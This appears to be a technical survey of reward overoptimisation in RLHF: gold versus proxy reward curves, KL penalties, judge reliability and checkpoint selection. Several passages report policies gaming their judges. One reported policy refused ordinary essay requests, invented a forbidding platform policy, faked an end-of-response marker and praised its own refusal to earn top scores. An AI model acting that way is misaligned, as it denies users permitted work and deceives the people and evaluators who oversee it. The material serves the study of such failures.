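# Measuring alignment with held-out judgements: gold and proxy reward curves, checkpoint choice, win rates and the alignment tax

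## How models are trained against a learned judge of quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model for tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write a formula for one. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality that people want.

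A reward model can fail as a stand-in for human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised a range of policies, from lightly to very hard, against one early version of their reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to people who compared them with human-written ones. With more optimisation, people rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward went with worse summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used much the same phrases, including the misspellings.

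The reward could not have exposed this, because each update treats a rise in the score as a gain, whether the summary has improved or its wording has exploited a mistake in the reward model. The training log shows progress in both cases. Testing on new prompts does not help either. *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Here the policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality. Detecting the problem requires a gold judgement, which is a separate assessment that is more trusted than the reward and kept out of training.

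The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 was pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, which is different from doing what a user asks. The first step is therefore supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good responses to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the model trains on imitating those responses. The fine-tuned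 model is the starting point for the remaining steps.

Next, the starting model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that they asked for marks out of ten in an earlier version of their work. They found that two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and that marks drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's changing output.

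The reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It can be smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

What links these numbers to the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

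P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the scores is larger if the choice was B.

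The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 on a reward curve has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the labellers' demonstrations. The formula also assumes that a single hidden score underlies every choice, so the fitting procedure treats two labellers who want different things from an answer as one inconsistent labeller.

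### KL divergence and the penalty on it

With the reward model in place, the last step is to change the policy so that its average reward goes up. How far it has changed is a quantity worth having in its own right, and the usual measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability under the starting model. Then

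KL = the sum over all responses y of p(y) × ln[p(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B, which the starting model produces equally often. If training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. It would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if the policy always answered A, and zero if the policy had not changed.

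Real responses contain many tokens, and each adds to the divergence, so the totals are larger in practice. Ziegler and colleagues kept the divergence of their policies at 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another, with continuations of about two dozen tokens. The policy that wrote the gymnastics summary had reached a divergence of 250.

Most RLHF training includes a charge for this movement, the KL penalty. Instead of maximising reward alone, it maximises

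average reward − β × KL,

where β is a number that the developer sets. Return to the two responses, with A scoring 2 and B scoring 1, and let β be 0.5. The unchanged policy earns 1.5. At 90% A it earns 1.9 in reward and pays 0.18 for its 0.37 nats, a net 1.72. A policy that always answers A earns the full 2 but pays 0.35, which leaves 1.65, so it does not pay to go all the way. The best policy under such an objective has a known form: multiply each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Here that gives 88% A. With β at 0.1 the charge is so light that the best policy answers A practically every time.

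Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. But the same β can lead to quite different divergences in two otherwise identical runs, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

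The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model but does not measure quality. Ziegler and colleagues learned this from a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the output close to natural language. They had instructed labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

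### Ways of applying the optimisation

Both OpenAI teams raised the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the policy responds to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each complete response. The update then makes a response's tokens more probable if the response scored better than expected, and less probable if it scored worse. A value model, another network trained alongside the policy, predicts the expected reward. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round. In PPO, the KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward at every token.

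A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute that training needs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each response's advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the update, is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3 thus become advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rewards of 2.00, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.02 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in proxy reward can change the policy as much as a large one.

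GRPO puts the KL term in the training objective rather than the reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method applied to a large general-purpose model. Comparing KL values across runs can mislead, because the iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the KL term measures distance from the last reset rather than from the original model.

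In best-of-n, the starting model draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but it is still optimisation, and it gets stronger as n grows. In the two-response example with n = 4, the system answers B only if all four draws are B, which happens one time in 16. It therefore answers A 94% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.46 nats. Lambert notes that in practice PPO moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does.

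Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward. The reward for which a policy would be best is β × ln[p(y)/q(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward, so the labellers' comparisons can train the policy directly, without sampling new responses during training. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14. The implied chance that a labeller picks the preferred response is then only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the two apart. DPO still has a proxy reward, but it is implicit in the policy,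 so there is no separate score to plot.

To build a rubric reward, someone writes a list of criteria for a good response and gives each a weight. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of those met. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67. PPO or GRPO can then maximise this reward like any other. Rafailov and colleagues mention a forerunner in which a language model followed a written rubric to label comparisons for attributes such as harmlessness. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's weights, but the reward still depends on what the criteria leave out and on what the judge model counts as meeting them.

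### Checkpoints

Training updates the policy's weights repeatedly, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone who has it can prompt it, score its responses months later, or release it instead of the last one saved. Best-of-n produces no checkpoints, so developers choose a value of n instead. The Reddit summarisers were not successive checkpoints either. Stiennon and colleagues trained them separately with different values of β, and their KL divergences order them from least to most optimised.

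Choosing among checkpoints requires a score, and the reward model is the most readily available source of one. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose checkpoints for two comparison models that they had fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks, keeping the copy of each with the highest reward on a validation set. That was reasonable because those models had never trained against the reward model, so it could provide an independent measure. PPO, however, trains a policy to increase that reward, so the same rule would favour the copy that had gone furthest in that direction, and even the worst of the Reddit summarisers would have scored well.

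## What makes a judgement count as gold

A gold judgement must be closer than the proxy to what people want from a response, its mistakes must differ from the proxy's, and it must have no influence on the training. A judgement that fails any of these conditions can miss a decline in response quality.

Suppose a policy answers medical questions, and the share of correct answers falls from 60% early in training to 50% late in training. Over the same period, the share of answers with a long list of warnings rises from 10% to 80%, and the list is equally common in correct and incorrect answers. The proxy passes every answer that is correct or includes the list. It therefore passes 64% of answers early and 90% late, so the reward rises while the answers get worse.

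Consider three possible gold judges for this policy:

- **Not close enough.** One judge gives a random verdict nine times in ten and the right verdict otherwise. It passes 51% of early answers and 50% of late ones, and with a few hundred test prompts nobody could tell that from no change.
- **Same mistakes.** Another judge is much better, but the list still misleads it half the time. It passes 62% early and 70% late. It is nearer the truth than the proxy at both points, yet it reports an improvement.
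- **Not kept out of training.** The last judge ignores the list but passes any answer with an invented citation. As long as the policy invents none, this judge reports 60% and 50%, which is correct. If the developer adds its score to the reward, the policy has a reason to invent citations, and the judge turns into a second proxy.

### Checking the conditions

Developers can compare both judges with expert labels on the same responses to see which is closer to the experts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where the gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Medical and science experts had marked written criteria as met or not met, giving about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and reaches 100 for perfect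 agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o mini, the weaker of the two judges that supplied training rewards, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel was closer to the experts.

The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. The expert labels are therefore little evidence that the panel is more accurate than this judge. For policies trained against the judge, the panel's usefulness depends mostly on whether it makes different mistakes. The experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not cover the unusual text that a heavily optimised policy can produce.

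We can also measure whether two judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response is better. They marked each judge's choice on every pair as right or wrong, then calculated how strongly the errors of different judges correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one is wrong, the other would then be wrong about 60% of the time, so a gold judge whose errors correlated this strongly with the proxy's would miss most of the proxy's mistakes.

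Choosing a judge from another company did little to solve this. Errors by frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, which is encouraging for the common setup where a small model supplies the reward and a frontier model supplies the gold score. However, the RewardBench responses came from models that had not been trained to exploit either judge, and shared weaknesses may matter more when a policy has been trained to do so.

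No test on the responses can show that gold judgements were kept separate from training, so evaluators have to rely on records of how the judgements were used. Gold scores can enter the reward directly. They can also influence the policy indirectly, for instance if the gold judge labels the proxy's training data or if developers rewrite a rubric after seeing gold scores. Even repeatedly using a gold test set to choose between checkpoints makes it less independent.

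### Where gold judgements come from

Using a larger reward model as the gold judge takes fewer resources than most alternatives because it scores each response in a single pass. But if it was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy, it learned from the same labelling mistakes, and its extra size does not remove them. Some experiments avoid this problem by defining the larger model's scores as the truth and using them to label the proxy's training data.

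A stronger judge model from another family costs more. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade every response during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade test responses every 20 steps. The stronger judge, Sonnet, did not supply the reward because its input text cost $3 per million tokens, 20 times GPT-4o mini's $0.15. Judge models also have weaknesses that human readers don't share. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checks, including one in which judges approved a response that consisted only of a colon. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved such single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time.

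A panel of judges costs as much as all its members combined, but it is not necessarily more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as failed only if all three judges rejected it. The combined verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science against the experts, slightly below the best single member in each field.

Some tasks allow a check against a known answer, such as a number in mathematics or a set of tests that a program must pass. These checks cost almost nothing to run, and their mistakes have different causes from a judge model's. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers in mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The correct answers they miss are often in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Program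 tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, a persistent attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

The remaining candidates are people, who either compare pairs of responses or, if they are experts, grade them in detail.

| Source of gold | Cost | Accuracy | Main blind spots |
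|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Low: one pass per response | Limited by the comparisons it learned from | Labelling mistakes that the proxy also learned |
| Stronger judge from another family | About 20 times the proxy's input price for Yang and colleagues | 79 to 81 macro-F1 against experts for Mahmoud and colleagues | Errors common to frontier models, and text written to sway a judge |
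| Panel of judges | The sum of its members | Close to its best member | Mistakes that the members share |
| Human comparisons | A reader's time for every pair | Two raters agree on roughly three pairs in four | Faults that a quick reading misses |
| Expert grading | A specialist's time for every response | Limited by disagreement among experts | Small samples, and questions outside the expert's field |
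| Known answer | Very low once the key or tests exist | High precision in mathematics, with many correct answers rejected | Unusual formats, poor reasoning behind a right answer, weak tests |

### The ceiling on human labels

Human raters often disagree, even though their judgement seems the natural standard for a system meant to please people. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed on 77.3%. For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed 73% of the time.

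Those figures limit how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose every pair has one better response and raters make independent mistakes. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time, since they agree when both are right (71% of pairs) or both are wrong (2.6%). A perfect judge would therefore match a single rater on only 84% of pairs. Another judge might reach the same figure by learning the raters' habits, and we could not distinguish it from the perfect judge by agreement rate alone.

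Collecting more labels reduces errors from carelessness. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three raters is right 93% of the time. But more labels don't help where people want different things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset in which 100 people each decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On some items they split almost evenly among the three answers. The majority label for such an item only shows which answer got the most votes, so a judge that gives another answer has not clearly made a mistake.

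Expert labels have the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues say their panel agrees with experts about as much as human graders agree with each other on two professional benchmarks, so a judge that scores 80 may have reached the limit of what those labels can measure. The experts judged 200 prompts to check the panel, which then graded the checkpoints, and this limited use of experts is typical of what is affordable.

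### Why a fixed bias cannot bend the curve

Yang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect gold judge can reveal a fall of a few points in quality, because comparing checkpoints requires only that the judge's bias stay constant. Let q be the true quality of a checkpoint and b the judge's bias, so that the gold score is q + b. If b is the same at two checkpoints, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the change in the gold score equals the change in quality. A judge that is always five points too generous raises the whole curve by five points, but it cannot make the curve turn down while the proxy rises. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret the divergence of the two curves, but not the size of the gap between them.

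The reasoning also covers a judge that makes mistakes at constant rates. If it passes a fraction FP of bad responses and fails a fraction FN of good ones, then

gold pass rate = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × share of good responses.

If the judge passes 20% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones, then a drop in the share of good responses from 60% to 50% lowers the gold pass rate from 62% to 55%. The judge's mistakes shrink the measured drop from ten points to seven, but the direction stays right as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

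All of this depends on the judge's errors staying constant as the policy changes. Late in training the policy writes in a different style, which the judge may score more harshly or more leniently. The change in the gold score is then the change in quality plus the change in bias. Yang and colleagues concede that the two curves cannot rule this out. In their medical run the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. If the judge had become three points stricter towards the late responses, that would explain the fall. In their science run the gold score fell by 21.5 points, which would take a much larger shift in bias to explain. They also found repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content in the late responses, which makes a real decline in quality the better explanation.

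A change in the judge's errors can also hide a decline. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that worked without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. The study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, but it shows how much a judge's error rate can depend on which model wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This tests the constant-bias assumption directly.

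### A policy that fooled the gold judge

The clearest case of a misleading gold curve comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a safer source of reward than one that scores immediately. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons at length and scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples that the gold judge had labelled.

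The non-reasoning judges learned only to predict the gold score. The reasoning judges first went through distillation, in which they learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then trained with GRPO to bring their scores closer to the gold judge's. Each judge then supplied the reward for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not seen. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

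With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, so training succeeded if judged by the curves alone.

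The researchers read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that help a person succeed, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a false marker for the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned what the user had asked for. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to catch it.

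The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a fixed opponent. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tactics to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

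Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict which policy would fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, yet it was the policy trained with the reasoning judge that fooled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without the gold judge's written reasoning. It scored 85.1, almost the same as the reasoning judge distilled from the gold judge, but its policies showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and a falling gold score.

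That comparison suggests the cause was that the distilled judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so a tactic that worked on one was likely to work on the other. The gold judge never scored a response during the policy's training, but its reasoning had shaped the reward, so it was not fully held out. GPT-4.1 is harder to explain this way because it was fully held out, having supplied neither labels nor reasoning, and still shared a weakness with the training judge.

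The fixed-bias argument therefore supports a conclusion only when the gold score falls while the proxy rises, because a constant bias cannot cause that. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found something that both judges wrongly reward. A developer can begin to tell these apart by reading a sample of the responses, which is how the refusals were found.

### Gold scores and human intent

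A person would have immediately spotted the essay refusals that fooled a model, but other failures fool people too. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and their labellers rated the results very highly. The researchers suspected that the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb that the models had learned to satisfy. If so, new raters using the same rules would also have given high scores. A human gold judgement records which response a person preferred after a limited time with limited knowledge. That person might prefer a different response after checking every claim, and training that rewards approval doesn't account for the difference.

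The wording of the question also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three frontier models to compare a trained policy with its starting model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The rubric mostly rewarded responses for including things, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete but longer and less accurate. Both results are gold in that neither influenced the training. Deciding which is closer to what people want requires a view about what a good medical answer is, which more grading can't provide.

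A gold score estimates quality by one chosen standard, so "true quality" is at best a convenient shorthand. The peak of a gold curve is the peak by that standard. A hospital that cares most about avoiding false statements and a company that cares most about thorough answers could reasonably keep different checkpoints from the same set.

### When several gold judgements agree

One response to all these doubts is to use several gold judges and trust what they agree on. How much the agreement is worth depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

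effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli applied it to nine models from seven families, using the majority of the 100 human annotators as the correct answer. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

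Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can produce false confidence in a small difference. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 prompts and had ten judges vote on each prompt. In 28% of the samples for one category of prompts, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each prompt once did not. They suggest using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' shared errors before interpreting agreement among the judges.

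For gold curves, agreement between judges is most useful when the concern is that one judge has drifted. If human raters, a judge model and a check against known answers all show a decline at about the same stage, a change in one judge's strictness is an unlikely explanation, because the three tend to err for different reasons. The same decline in scores from three frontier models is weaker evidence, though still better than a decline from one. Agreement that a policy has improved is less trustworthy, because training reinforces whatever judges reward, and that may include something all of them wrongly reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave the policies high marks, but the researchers who read the responses disagreed with both models.

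## Measured curves of gold and proxy reward

A plot of average proxy and gold scores against the amount of optimisation shows overoptimisation when the gold curve turns down while the proxy curve keeps rising. For such a plot, researchers must choose a scale for the scores, the number of responses to score at each point, and a measure of optimisation. Each choice limits what a reader can conclude from the curves.

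### Putting both scores on one scale

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and two reward models may spread their scores differently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) subtracted the starting model's average from every score, so that both curves begin at zero. They then divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

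Gao and colleagues also had to rescale the proxies' scores, because the training labels always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gold difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. A proxy trained on these labels might learn a difference of 2 instead, which corresponds to 88%, and its curve would then be four times too steep. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set.

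Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, plot the gold score on the left-hand axis and the proxy score on the right, with separate scales, so the vertical distance between the two curves has no meaning. The horizontal position of the gold peak is still correct, because shifting or stretching a curve vertically doesn't move its highest point sideways.

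### Scoring enough responses

One prompt tells us very little. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
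| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score cannot fall here as n grows, because the proxy has more answers to choose from. The gold score goes up, down and up again. A smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts.

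This takes a lot of compute when n is large. Coste and colleagues estimate that generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scoring them with both models, took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Like Gao and colleagues, they reused a single pool of answers for every value of n. Both groups sorted the pool by proxy score and calculated how often each answer would have the highest proxy score among n picked at random.

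For example, a pool of four answers might have gold scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest. For n = 1, the expected gold score is the plain average, 0.35. There are six possible pairs, and the second answer has the higher proxy score in one of them, the third in two and the fourth in three. The expected gold score for n = 2 is therefore (0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4)/6, or 0.45. It stays at 0.45 for n = 3 and falls to 0.40 for n = 4, where the fourth answer is always chosen. Four answers are enough to produce a gold curve that rises and falls, but a real experiment needs far more for a reliable curve.

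### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The horizontal axis could simply be training steps. But a step at a high learning rate changes the policy more than a step at a low one, and best-of-n has no steps at all. Researchers therefore usually plot scores against the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. To see where this comes from, rank all the starting model's responses by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of its draws that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and KL is the average logarithm of the ratio, log n + (n − 1) × log u. Under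 this density log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each extra nat requires nearly three times as many draws, so best-of-n curves stop at low divergences because extending them takes too much compute.

The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. For the earlier model that answers A or B with equal probability, the true divergence at n = 4 was 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true value can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, but the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below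 one. Long answers easily meet that condition, but one-word answers may not.

Many plots use the square root of KL instead, which Gao and colleagues call d. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Moving the A-or-B model from 50% A to 60% gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and moving it to 70% gives 0.082, about four times as much for twice the distance. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29, so d behaves more like a distance. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL also grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time.

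### Why KL cannot compare methods

KL orders runs sensibly within one method but can badly mislead across methods, because a policy can change a great deal without getting any better or worse. Suppose a response contains 20 places where two phrasings are equally good and equally likely, such as "do not" and "don't". A policy that always picks the first phrasing has moved 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, which is further than best-of-60,000, with no change in quality. A policy that stops giving a dangerous answer it used to give once in 100 draws moves by only 0.01 nats.

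Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold reward, and far more to decline from that peak. Best-of-n only selects among responses the starting model already writes, whereas each PPO step modifies the policy left by the previous step, and changes unrelated to the reward can accumulate.

Later work suggests that much of this extra divergence is avoidable. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified class of models, that best-of-n comes close to the ideal solution of the KL-constrained problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest reward any policy could earn at a given KL on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n nearly reached it, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. A KL of 10 nats therefore reflects a different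 amount of optimisation under PPO than under best-of-n.

The proxy score is a better common axis because both methods optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Even two PPO experiments may report different quantities as KL. The direct estimate averages log[p(y)/q(y)] over a sample of responses, but it is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of that logarithm. For the A-or-B model at 90% A, their formula gives 0.28 nats, while the true divergence is 0.37. The two quantities are close when the model has changed little but can differ a lot when it has changed more, so a peak at 100 nats in one paper may not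 match a peak at 100 nats in another.

### The founding experiment

A systematic study of these curves using human labels would have been very expensive, because fitting a formula takes many points and the differences between neighbouring points are small. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its scores as the truth.

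A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The researchers used 90,000 to train proxy reward models and the rest to test them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model, just as a real reward model is simpler than the people whose judgements it imitates. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies, which did little better than chance.

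Each proxy then supplied the reward for best-of-n and for PPO, with no KL penalty in the main runs. The gold model scored the results but was not otherwise used in the optimisation. The average gold score rose and later fell with both methods, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers looked for formulas that would fit all these gold curves. With d as the square root of KL, they settled on

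gold score = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and

gold score = d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

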